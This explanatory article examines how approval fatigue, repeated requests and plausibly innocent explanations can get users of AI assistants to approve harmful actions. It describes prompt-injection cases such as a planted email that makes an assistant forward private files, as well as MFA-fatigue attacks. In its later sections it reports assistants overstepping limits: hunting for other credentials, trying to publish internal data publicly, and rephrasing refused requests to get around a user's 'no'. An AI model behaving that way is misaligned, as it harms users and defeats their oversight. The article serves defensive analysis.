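# Notification fatigue and plausible deniability as attacks on users of AI assistants

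## Permission prompts and how they can be turned against the user

An AI assistant, often called an "agent" in the technical literature, is a system built on a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email, files, a web browser or a computer's command line. Because it can send messages, delete files and buy things as well as write text, many products make it stop before certain actions and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny the action. This safeguard depends on the user's judgment. Repeated prompts can wear down the user's attention or resistance until they approve requests by reflex. An innocent explanation can make a harmful request look routine at the time and like an honest mistake afterwards.

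### From a request to an action

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to act. When the user writes "move my Thursday flight to Friday and let the hotel know", the software passes that sentence to the model with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings. A call to the email tool, for example, might include a recipient, a subject, a body and a list of attachments. The software runs the call and adds the result, such as a search result, the text of a message or an error, to what the model reads next. The model then writes another call or, if nothing is left to do, an answer to the user. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats from a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, lists tool use, planning and memory among an agent's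 core capabilities. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools to an assistant.

A permission prompt appears after the model has written out an action in full but before the action runs. Products differ on which actions require one. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, while its standard rules allow file reads and text searches without asking. This exemption is sensible because reading changes nothing, but it also means an assistant can take in a stranger's hostile instructions without any prompt. The user's first chance to object then comes when the assistant is about to act on them.

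Most prompts let the user choose how long an approval lasts. Allowing an action "once" covers only the call on the screen, so an identical call a minute later brings a new prompt. "For this session" typically covers every later call of the same kind until the user ends the conversation. "Always" creates a standing rule that approves a whole class of later actions in advance, including next month's. Products use different labels and, more importantly, differ in what they count as "the same kind". Someone who clicks "always" on a harmless email reply may have allowed only replies to one colleague, or all outgoing mail.

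Claude Code users often grant broad permissions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic treats this as essentially equivalent, because an assistant that can run Python freely can write a program to do anything the missing permission would have allowed. About 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks. These users may never see a prompt before a harmful command, because they gave permission weeks earlier while thinking about something else.

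### Sixty prompts in a day

Suppose a user asks an assistant to handle a day's email and travel. It answers messages, moves a flight, books a hotel and files receipts, and by evening it has asked for permission 60 times. Fifty-nine of those requests are what they appear to be. The other, made mid-afternoon, is to forward a folder of private documents (a passport scan, a tenancy contract and two bank statements) to a stranger. The stated reason is that the hotel needs them to confirm the booking.

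The case is invented, but sixty is not an outlandish number. Anthropic writes that Claude Code prompts developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. Sixty is still a guess for this user, because programming probably generates more tool calls than correspondence does, and some assistants would ask for permission far less often.

If the user approves everything without looking, she is right 59 times out of 60. Reading each prompt carefully takes her a few seconds and turns up a problem only once. In these conditions users can develop notification fatigue, the loss of attention or resistance that comes from receiving too many messages that demand a response. When this happens with permission prompts it is called approval fatigue, and the user keeps approving requests but stops reviewing them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls it "confirmation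 fatigue" and doesn't think that clicking "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts they see. At that rate a user would refuse about two of the sixty prompts, but the rate doesn't show whether the prompt about the forwarded folder would be one of them.

An attacker can exploit notification fatigue without causing it. Ordinary tasks produce harmless permission prompts throughout the day, and a user who has already approved many of them is more likely to approve a malicious one. An attacker could also trigger extra prompts to increase the fatigue.

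The hotel's supposed need for documents is a different kind of attack, one that would work even on an alert user. Plausible deniability is the ability to give an innocent account of one's conduct that the available evidence does not refute. A deniable request is a request for a harmful permission that has a believable innocent explanation. Hotels do ask for identification, so the explanation fits what the user is doing when she reads it. If someone later asks why her bank statements went to a stranger, the innocent explanation is still that the assistant misjudged what the hotel wanted and she agreed. SecureFlag, a security-training company, points out that because the person performs the final step, the logs show the user's approval, and the assistant's part in persuading her is hard to detect.

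### Who may stand behind the request

The most obvious suspect is an outsider who never touches the user's computer. Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an assistant reads, such as an email or web page, to redirect it from the user's task. It works because the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model in the same stream of text. OWASP traces the weakness to this lack of separation between data and instructions. In the example, a message that resembles a booking confirmation would contain a line, perhaps invisible to a human reader, directing the assistant to send the folder. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using legitimate authority that they lack, which here is the assistant's access to the user's files.

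*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) describes several demonstrations of attacks on AI assistants. In one case study, a single crafted email caused Microsoft's M365 Copilot to send everything it had access to in that context to an address the attacker controlled. In simulated banking tasks, fairly simple injections got assistants to email account details and addresses to attackers in about 20% of attempts on average, while a study of five web-browsing agents reported success rates above 80%. Another benchmark found that injections partly took over the agent in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers achieved their full goal much less often. These results vary too widely to establish a general success rate.

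The older tests are also becoming outdated. In a 2026 evaluation, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between the two companies is hard to interpret because Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and the attacks had been tuned on one of its older models. Still, the spread suggests that the danger from a hostile email depends heavily on which model reads it. Neither these tests nor the older ones show whether a person looking at a permission prompt would have caught the attacks that succeeded.

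A malicious extension or app that the user installed, perhaps a travel-booking add-on, can produce the same request through hostile text or code. Anthropic's account of prompt injection already includes instructions planted in a tool's output, whereas OWASP lists compromised components separately under "supply chain compromise", which covers models and software libraries as well as tools. The separate entry makes sense from the user's point of view. She may never have heard of the sender of an email, but she chose the add-on, so she gives some trust to a request that seems to come from it.

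Some cases involve no attacker. An overeager assistant may understand the goal and work towards it, but take a step the user would not have approved. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for is called overreach, whether or not anyone intended harm. Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents among its own staff. In one, an assistant ran into a login error and, instead of asking, began searching through settings files for other credentials it could use. Anthropic also reports a more recent case, which is the closest match to the forwarded folder. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but a model that checks actions before they run stopped it. Microsoft similarly notes that a system can be "working as designed" while taking steps a human would be unlikely to approve, because the boundaries were unclear or the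 permissions too broad.

A plain mistake is a little different because the assistant has the facts wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant that believes a resource is only for testing when other people share it. Anthropic's log also includes a case where a user said "cancel my job" and the assistant tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. An assistant that made the same mistake with an address book would send a passport scan to the wrong contact named Martin.

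The last possibility is an assistant that pursues a goal of its own. OWASP describes this as a strategy that emerges without direct malicious input. In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) reported that some agents were already showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", citing an incident at the coding company Replit. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it was not seeing such behaviour in practice, though it tested every model for it. Part of this disagreement may be over definitions, since Anthropic classifies a destructive shortcut an assistant takes to finish the user's task as overeagerness, however bad the outcome.

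The user sees one line of text: "Forward four files to this address, because the hotel needs them." The wording can be identical whether a thief planted the request, an add-on supplied it, or the assistant guessed wrong about what hotels require. The model composes the tool call after reading everything in its context, and the prompt displays that call, often with the model's own explanation, but without a reliable record of where the request came from. So the user can't tell malicious requests from mistaken ones by studying the wording, but she can check which files would be sent, to whom, and whether she asked for anything of the kind. Anthropic also focuses on the action, from an engineering perspective, and holds that the defence is to block it whatever the cause.

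Assistants overreach and make mistakes even when no one is attacking them, and their users know this. A permission request planted by an attacker therefore has a plausible innocent explanation, which would be much less plausible if assistants misbehaved only under attack.

### How researchers have classified the threat

*AI Agent Traps* sorts attacks by the part of the system they target. Five of its six classes concern what an assistant perceives, how it reasons, what it remembers, what it does, and how many assistants behave together. The sixth, "human-in-the-loop traps", turns the assistant against the person supervising it. Franklin and colleagues imagine outputs designed to induce approval fatigue, and benign-looking technical summaries that a non-expert would probably authorise. They add that a trap might get the overseer to click a malicious link.

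The paper is cautious about human-in-the-loop traps. It places them in a "more theoretical" group that the researchers expect to emerge as agents spread, and describes systematic attacks on the overseer as "largely unexplored". Franklin made a stronger claim in a social media post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, writing that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper's main example for the human class is an incident report in which hidden text made AI summarisers repeat ransomware commands as if they were repair instructions, which users were likely to follow. This is a real case of an assistant being used to reach human victims, but it does not involve a permission prompt, and "likely to follow" does not establish how many people did.

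The other classification is OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025. Its ninth entry is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, summarise it as follows: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". The past tense implies that this has happened, and they also say that none of the ten risks is theoretical. However, they name example incidents for six of the risks, but not for this one.

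OWASP's longer guide fits the example better because it separates two threats. "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" exploits the limits of human cognition, while in "Human Manipulation" the user's trust in the assistant lowers her scepticism. The sixty prompts belong mostly under the first and the hotel's paperwork under the second, though a user can face both in one afternoon.

These taxonomies set out how an attack could work, but they don't measure how often anyone tries one or how often it succeeds. OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to its list, and that experts from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST also reviewed it, so the list is good evidence of what informed people worry about. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that many of their categories have no standard benchmark, and that until someone builds one, the robustness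 of the assistants already in use "remains unknown".

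## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

Web browsers, phones and hospital computers interrupted people with warnings long before AI assistants did, and researchers have spent years measuring how often people read them. People tend to call the neglect "fatigue", but that word covers at least three causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Reading the warnings can take more time and effort than it saves. A familiar message gets less attention than a new one, even when the reader isn't tired. And people who are looking for something rare often miss it.

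### Reading can cost more than it saves

Imagine a user who never gets tired or distracted and simply doesn't want to waste money. A prompt takes her some time to read properly, and c is what that time is worth to her. The request is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful, reading gives her a chance d of noticing, and noticing spares her a loss of L. On average, reading pays only when

p × d × L > c

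Suppose one prompt in 500 is harmful, careful reading catches 80% of the harmful ones, and each one that gets through costs a user $200. Reading a prompt carefully then saves her, on average, 1/500 × 0.8 × $200, or $0.32. If reading takes 20 seconds and she values her time at $60 an hour, it costs her about $0.33, which is about a cent more than it saves. If only one prompt in 5,000 is harmful, the saving drops to about three cents and the cost stays the same, so reading would be worthwhile only if it took her less than two seconds.

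She could also skim. Suppose a two-second glance at the recipient and the file names catches 30% of harmful requests. If one request in 500 is harmful, the glance saves an average of 12 cents and costs about three cents of her time, so skimming is better than either reading carefully or not reading at all. If one in 5,000 is harmful, the glance saves only about one cent, so even skimming isn't worth her time.

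In the invented example, one of the day's sixty prompts would have sent her passport scan to a stranger. Careful reading was worthwhile that day, but she could know that only afterwards. If she gets sixty prompts every day and one such prompt a year, the rate is about one in 22,000. Reading everything would take 20 minutes a day, or roughly $7,300 of her time a year, and would save her an expected $160. The loss from the harmful prompt would have to exceed about $9,000 before reading everything was worth her time.

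*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) made this argument about security advice in general. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, held that users who ignore such advice are behaving rationally, because following it is a greater burden on them than the attacks are. In Herley's version, advice is worth following only if the burden is smaller than Δp × H (p × d in the formula above), where H is the harm to a victim and Δp is how much the advice lowers the chance of becoming one. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice against it must take less than 0.98 seconds a day to follow.

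Following security advice can take far more time than it saves. Herley estimated that 0.37% of users a year fell for phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords. If each victim spent ten hours cleaning up, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year. A user who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. The tradeoff was even worse for certificate warnings, which a browser displays when it can't confirm a website's identity, because Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm.

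Burdens like these also add up across unrelated demands. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the burden and benefit to them personally, and compliance fell off past a certain point. If users have a similar limit, the sixtieth prompt of the day may go unread even when reading it would be worthwhile, because the first fifty-nine used up the user's patience. Seventeen interviews can't show where the limit lies or whether it is sharp. But *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people skipped security rules mainly because the rules seemed to get in the way of their work.

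The argument for not reading is weaker when losses vary a lot. At one harmful prompt in 5,000, reading is worth about three cents if the loss is $200 and $8 if it is $50,000. Either loss is easy to put into the formula, but the user often has to read a prompt to find out how much she could lose. Herley complains that security experts motivate people with worst cases when users care about average harm. That is fair when the worst case is ten hours on the phone to a bank. But someone who could lose her savings has good reason to put more effort into reading than the average loss would justify, just as people pay more for insurance than their average loss.

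This reasoning also fails when somebody else bears the loss. Herley notes that American banks refunded nearly all the money that fraudsters took from customers' accounts, so a customer's own loss, L, was close to zero. An employee whose assistant can reach the company's customer records is in a similar position. If the records leaked, she might get a reprimand, while thousands of strangers might lose their privacy. She may be right that reading the prompts isn't worth her effort, but the strangers would still want her to read them.

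Treating p as a fixed number is also a problem because attackers respond to what users do. Herley observes that phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, since their operators preferred to go without one rather than risk triggering a warning. So certificate warnings were nearly all false alarms partly because real attackers avoided them. If users stopped reading permission prompts altogether, attackers would have more reason to send harmful requests, and a p estimated beforehand would be too low.

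This shows that people would still ignore some prompts even if everyone had perfect attention. It doesn't show that users do the calculation, and most of them don't know what p is.

### Familiar messages get less attention

Habituation occurs when repetition alone weakens a person's response to a stimulus, whether or not they are tired. On the usual account, the brain forms a model of a message the first time it appears and automatically compares later messages with it. When they match, the person responds less and relies on the stored model instead of looking again. Because this happens without a decision, it can affect even a user who would gain a great deal from reading the message.

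*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked how people got used to repeated warnings over five consecutive working days. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour at the same time each day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In each session they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 40 different security warnings shown four times each, and rated how severe each warning was. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings were repeated within a session, and activity in the insula fell from day to day. Participants' eyes fixed on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. The study also included software screens that participants had not seen before, which made it possible to separate habituation from a general decline in attention over the session.

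The response partly recovered after a night without warnings, but not enough to offset the overall decline. In an earlier brain-scanning study, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, activity in the visual processing centres fell dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning.

The scanner experiment measured brain activity rather than decisions, and it took place in an artificial setting where people saw 260 images a day. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on people's own phones. For three weeks, 102 students used an app store that the researchers had built but pretended to have no connection with. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps, and before each installation the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one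 of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or recording from the microphone at any time. The students had to pass a quiz on the list, and the researchers warned them that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks they rejected 64%, and those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%.

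The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than the sixty on a busy day with an assistant. More than a third of those warnings contained a forbidden permission, so rarity doesn't explain the decline either. Incentives are harder to rule out, because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, and some of them may have realized this. However, another group of students, with the same instructions and the same lack of consequences, saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. Their rejection rate also started at 87%, but it fell only to 76%. The first group finished 21 points lower, which is difficult to explain except by the sameness of its warnings.

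### Harmless notifications can dull the response to warnings

An assistant's permission prompts usually share one layout and one set of buttons, whatever the request. A user may never have seen a request to forward her bank statements to a stranger, but she has seen the same dialog box all day. It therefore matters more whether her habit of not reading the box carries over to the new request than whether she gets used to any particular warning.

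Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this online with 600 people, who had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as a drawing or a photograph. After each picture, a small box reported the participant's score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. In place of one of these boxes, a security warning appeared, apparently triggered by the website the picture came from. Half the participants saw it after the first picture, before any score boxes, and the rest saw it after dismissing fourteen.

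The warning that looked most like the score box was a website's request for the user's location. The odds that people would click through it were 2.6 times as high after fourteen boxes as when it came first, a rise from about 25% of people to about 46%. The odds nearly doubled for the next most similar warning, a request to install a browser add-on, though the statistical evidence was weaker. The odds did not change significantly for two messages about opening or saving risky files, which looked quite different from the score box. With only about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small change. The four warnings also asked for different things, so their appearance may not be the whole explanation.

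Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. They dismissed it no faster after fourteen score boxes than at the start, which is evidence against general tiredness. Vance and colleagues concede that participants might have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click, and that their experiment can't fully separate those explanations from habituation. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later article with the same main title, adds two field experiments and another brain-imaging study in which habituation spread from notifications to warnings. Because the process is unconscious, it may affect even people who can tell notifications from warnings when they think about it.

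Years earlier, *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) had found signs of the same thing on a much larger scale. The researchers showed twelve variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice lowered the rate of consent, which surprised the researchers because social psychologists had found that politeness helps. They argue that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one, and that unusual wording interrupted the habit. They inferred the habit from response times and from how often people consulted the online help, so the evidence is less direct than a controlled comparison of people with and without the earlier exposure. But the participants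 were making real decisions, and they had chosen to install a privacy tool.

### Rare targets and too many reminders

A user who overcomes both problems and examines every prompt may still miss a harmful one, because harmful prompts are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of other objects, a simplified version of airport luggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They missed more when tools were rare partly because people who seldom find anything give up sooner on each display.

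The displays kept changing and the volunteers were searching on purpose, so this isn't habituation in the sense of the scanner study. But the cost-of-reading calculation assumed that d would stay at 0.8 when harmful prompts became ten times rarer, and rarity also makes readers worse at spotting them. If d fell to 0.6, the three-cent saving would shrink to about 2.4 cents.

It is uncertain how far the effect carries over to permission prompts, which are a line or two of text rather than a cluttered picture. Some of the misses may also be slips of the finger by people who have got used to pressing "no". When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, although Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder displays. A user who allows an email by reflex and notices a second later usually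 can't correct the mistake, because the email has already been sent.

Experience makes matters worse, because people who learn about risks from their own history give too little weight to rare outcomes. *Warning* (2026), an article about warnings that backfire, builds its model on this observation. After 500 approvals without a problem, a user may behave as though the risk were zero.

Repeated prompts can lose their effect even on trained people in high-stakes work. Clinical software reminds doctors about things such as overdue tests, but many of the reminders are irrelevant or repeat something the doctor has already considered. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed responses from 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder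 in the same visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

Ancker and colleagues detected no effect of workload by itself, and clinicians did not grow steadily less responsive to a newly introduced alert over the months. A simple fatigue explanation predicts both effects. The lack of a steady decline also fits poorly with the three-week decline among the students with their phones. The clinicians seem instead to have been sorting through too many messages of little value, and a doctor who dismisses a reminder for the second time may be right. The study was also observational. Patients with complicated conditions set off more reminders and give the doctor more reasons to dismiss a reminder, so the 30% is probably not all due to the reminders themselves.

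### Many people do heed browser warnings

By about 2010 many security researchers had concluded from laboratory studies that warnings don't work. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against what people did at home and at work. They measured how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in the early summer of 2013, using data that the Chrome and Firefox browsers sent back automatically with users' consent. A "click-through" means that the user dismissed the warning and continued to the website.

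| Warning | Click-through, Firefox | Click-through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. Akhawe and Felt suggest that the earlier studies exaggerated the problem, partly because they tested designs that browsers had since replaced and partly because the laboratory setting affected how participants behaved. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

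In both browsers, people clicked through identity warnings far more often than malware and phishing warnings, which fits the argument about the effort of reading fairly well. Nearly every malware and phishing warning was correct, so a user who stopped to read one was probably avoiding real harm. Identity warnings often came from a harmless mistake in a website's set-up.

Repetition seems to matter as well. Chrome's most common identity warning, for a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, had a click-through rate of 81.8%, against 57.4% for the less common warning about an expired certificate. People also clicked through the common one faster, about half of them within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as warning fatigue. But users may also have learned that the common error was usually harmless, and click times can't show whether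 someone has stopped paying attention or has correctly recognised a false alarm.

The 37-point gap between the browsers on identity warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a website, while Chrome asked again on every visit, so a user who kept returning to one misconfigured site could produce many click-throughs in Chrome and only one in Firefox. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright instead of offering a choice, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap. The warnings' wording and layout differed too. When Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, which is evidence that users had not stopped looking at warnings altogether.

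Android phones supply the opposite case. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android then displayed whenever someone installed an app. The researchers surveyed 308 users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only about 17% paid attention to the list. According to slides by one of the researchers, Egelman (2012), 42% of the laboratory participants were completely unaware that the permissions existed. That is only ten or eleven people, but they had all installed apps and must have been shown the list many times.

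Attention alone wouldn't have been enough. Only 3% of people in the survey correctly answered all the questions about what permissions meant. In the formula, d was very low, because people can't spot a harmful request by reading a list if they don't know what the request would allow. This gives them another sensible reason to stop reading.

An assistant's permission prompts resemble the Android list more than the malware warning. The malware warning filled the page with advice to turn back, and that advice was nearly always right. A permission prompt appears during ordinary work, and the correct answer is usually yes. The browser figures are good evidence that people can respond well to an interruption they have learned to trust, but not that they will read sixty routine ones.

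### The dispute over "decision fatigue"

People often explain careless approvals with a different theory, that each decision uses up a limited mental resource and makes later decisions worse. "Decision fatigue" in this sense is closely related to ego depletion, the idea in psychology that self-control runs down with use. Many early experiments supported ego depletion, but larger ones have given it little support. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) also found a tiny effect, with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants. The theory is still disputed, because its defenders reply that the tasks in such replications may be too mild to deplete anyone.

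Repeated prompts are a poor safeguard whether or not people have a mental resource that runs out. Even a rested user has little reason to read prompts when harmful requests are rare enough, and her attention to a familiar box can fall by the second time she sees it. Habituation still appeared in the tests that used the yellow duck and the unfamiliar software screens to separate it from tiredness. A fall over a session in reviewers' block rate, the share of harmful actions they refuse, is therefore not by itself evidence of a depleted resource.

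Recovery after a rest is also consistent with both depletion and habituation. In the scanner study, attention to the warnings partly returned overnight, as it would if sleep had restored a depleted mental resource. But habituation also fades when people haven't seen a stimulus for a while, because they forget what it looked like. A break may therefore help a user who isn't depleted, but it will do little for her if she skips prompts because reading them isn't worth the effort.

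## Asking again until the user gives in

An attacker can use repetition in two ways. One is to hide a harmful request among many harmless ones, so that a user who has stopped reading the prompts approves it with the rest. The other is to repeat the same request until refusing is more trouble than giving in. This second method can work even on a user who reads every prompt, knows what the request is for, and has already refused it.

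Repeated requests favour the attacker, who needs the user to approve by mistake only once. A refusal usually blocks only the request on the screen, and the next one can arrive a second later. But an approval takes effect at once, and afterwards it is often too late to refuse because the email has been sent or a stranger has logged in.

### How the chance of approval grows

Let q be the chance that a user approves any one request, and suppose for now that her earlier answers don't affect her later ones. She refuses a single request with probability 1 − q and refuses all of n requests with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that she approves at least one is therefore

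1 − (1 − q)^n

If a user has a 1% chance of approving each request, the chance that she approves at least one is about 10% after ten requests, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100. It passes 50% at the 69th request. She is probably more likely than that to approve a permission prompt from her own assistant, since she expects such prompts and usually approves them. If she had a 10% chance of approving a particular harmful request, seven attempts would make approval more likely than not.

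Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple sign-in approval request on the first try. A simple request is one the user can approve by tapping a button or entering her usual PIN, without copying anything from the login screen.

That figure is a share of users, though, and the formula requires a probability for each request. A 1% share could mean that every user has a 1% chance of approving each request. It could also mean that one user in a hundred approves anything and the rest never give in, in which case asking everyone a hundred times would persuade no more users than asking once. Real users are probably somewhere in between, and those who refuse the first request are likely to be more careful than average. So 63% isn't an estimate of how often a hundred requests succeed against one person.

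An attacker with many targets can avoid this difficulty. Sending one request to each of a hundred randomly chosen users gives a 63% chance of at least one approval, whichever kind of users they are. ITPro's *What is multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue* points out that attackers need only a tiny fraction of users to approve. If an attacker can get into a company through any employee's account, it doesn't help much that most employees are careful.

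The assumption that answers are independent is also unrealistic, and the real chance of approval can be higher or lower than it implies. Suppose q starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point with every request because the user is getting annoyed. After 20 requests, there is about a 70% chance that she has approved one, compared with 18% if q had stayed the same. If each request instead makes her more suspicious and cuts q in half, the total chance never exceeds about 2%, however many requests the attacker sends.

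Whether repeated requests lead people to refuse or approve probably depends on which response stops the interruption. In the study of clinical reminders by Ancker and colleagues, doctors accepted fewer reminders as the share of repeats rose. Dismissing a reminder was the quick way to get on with the appointment. But when a phone buzzes again after every refusal, the user stops it by approving.

Giving in can look sensible. Suppose each refusal takes five seconds, which costs a user who values her time at $60 an hour about eight cents. If she thinks there is a one-in-500 chance that the request is harmful, and that the harm would cost her $200, approving it has an expected cost of 40 cents. If she expects five more requests, refusing them all would cost her about 42 cents, which is more than approving. At two in the morning, fewer requests would be enough, because being woken up is worse than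 losing five seconds.

Her mistake is to keep using the one in 500 estimate, which might be reasonable for an ordinary prompt. Each time a request returns after she refuses it, she should raise her estimate and be less willing to approve, even though approving would end the annoyance.

### Flooding people with sign-in requests

Many services check a user's password and then send a request to her phone to confirm that she is signing in. This protects the account if somebody steals the password. But a thief with the password can trigger a request by trying to log in, as often as the service allows. Security specialists call these repeated requests an "MFA fatigue" attack, after multi-factor authentication, which means requiring more than one proof of identity.

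An attacker got into the ride-hailing company Uber this way in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed it. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which blocked access at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

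From there the attacker reached several other employees' accounts and gained greater permissions on internal tools, including the company's Slack. The attacker posted a message to a company-wide channel, changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image, and downloaded some internal messages. The attacker also accessed information in the finance team's invoice tool. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or the systems that run its apps.

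Uber's statement doesn't give the number of requests, how long they went on or why the contractor finally accepted. It also doesn't mention a message from someone posing as IT support. The attacker claimed to have texted an Uber employee as "corporate IT" and persuaded the employee to reveal a password, according to the security firm HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*.

The two accounts disagree about where the password came from, which affects what we can conclude from the case. If someone claiming to be from IT was in touch with the contractor while the requests were arriving, the contractor may have approved because the requests now had an explanation, not because of exhaustion. The breach is good evidence that a person can refuse several times and then approve, but weaker evidence that repetition alone was responsible.

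Attacks of this kind were clearly increasing in 2022, according to Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security. In 2026 SmarterMSP, a publication for companies that manage other businesses' computer systems, still described the technique as effective, because many organisations turn on the second sign-in step and then leave it alone. That judgment comes from people who deal with these attacks, and it doesn't establish how common they are.

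Repeated sign-in requests also help the defender, because they reveal the attacker. Weinert notes that if a user is getting repeated requests, someone else has her correct password, so the service can make her change it. Microsoft's main remedy was to make users type in a number from the login screen, which they can't see unless they started the login. SmarterMSP also recommends an alert when prompts repeat, even if no login has failed. It quotes Erik Gruwe, who runs an IT services company, as saying of a user who denies five requests and approves the sixth that "that's not authentication—that's surrender", though a system that checked only the last answer would record a normal sign-in.

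Repeated requests are a less reliable sign of an attack when they come from an AI assistant. An assistant may repeat a request simply because a connection dropped or because it needs the same permission for the next file. A request repeated straight after a refusal is more suspicious, but even then the assistant may have misunderstood why the user said no.

### Nagging by websites and apps

Ordinary companies use a milder form of the same pressure. Designers call it "nagging" when an app or website keeps interrupting people with a request they have already turned down. An app might ask for access to the user's contacts, offer only "yes" and "not now", and ask again the following week. Because the user has no way to answer "never", the requests stop only if she says yes.

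Websites often do this with notifications, the messages a site can send when its page isn't open. The site needs permission, which the browser requests in a standard box. If the visitor chooses "block", the browser normally prevents the site from opening that box again. Some sites get around this by showing an imitation of the box first and opening the real one only if the visitor says yes. The browser doesn't record a no to the imitation, so the site can ask again on the next visit.

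The stakes are much lower than at Uber, and a visitor who gives in can usually change the setting later. But both cases depend on nobody having to record a refusal. When a browser records "block", the first refusal is final, and the site gains nothing by asking again. If the site asks through its own box instead, the browser doesn't record the refusal, so the site can keep asking.

### Assistants that look for another way

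An AI assistant can also get around a refusal even if no one designed it to. When a user denies a permission prompt, the software reports to the model that the action didn't run, and the model continues with the task. It may ask the user what she would prefer, or look for another way to get the same result, as it would if a file were missing.

Suppose the user refuses to let her assistant forward the folder of private documents to the "hotel". The assistant might next ask to put the folder on a shared drive and send a link. If she refuses that, it might ask to send only the passport scan. Granting any of these requests would do her much the same harm, but the software treats them as different actions, so her refusal of one doesn't apply to the others. They may not look like repeats to her either. So the number of attempts, n in the formula, can grow without the suspicion that repeating an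 identical request would cause.

The assistant that looked for other credentials after a login error was working around a technical failure, not a user's refusal. But a model that has learned to work around obstacles may treat a refusal as another obstacle.

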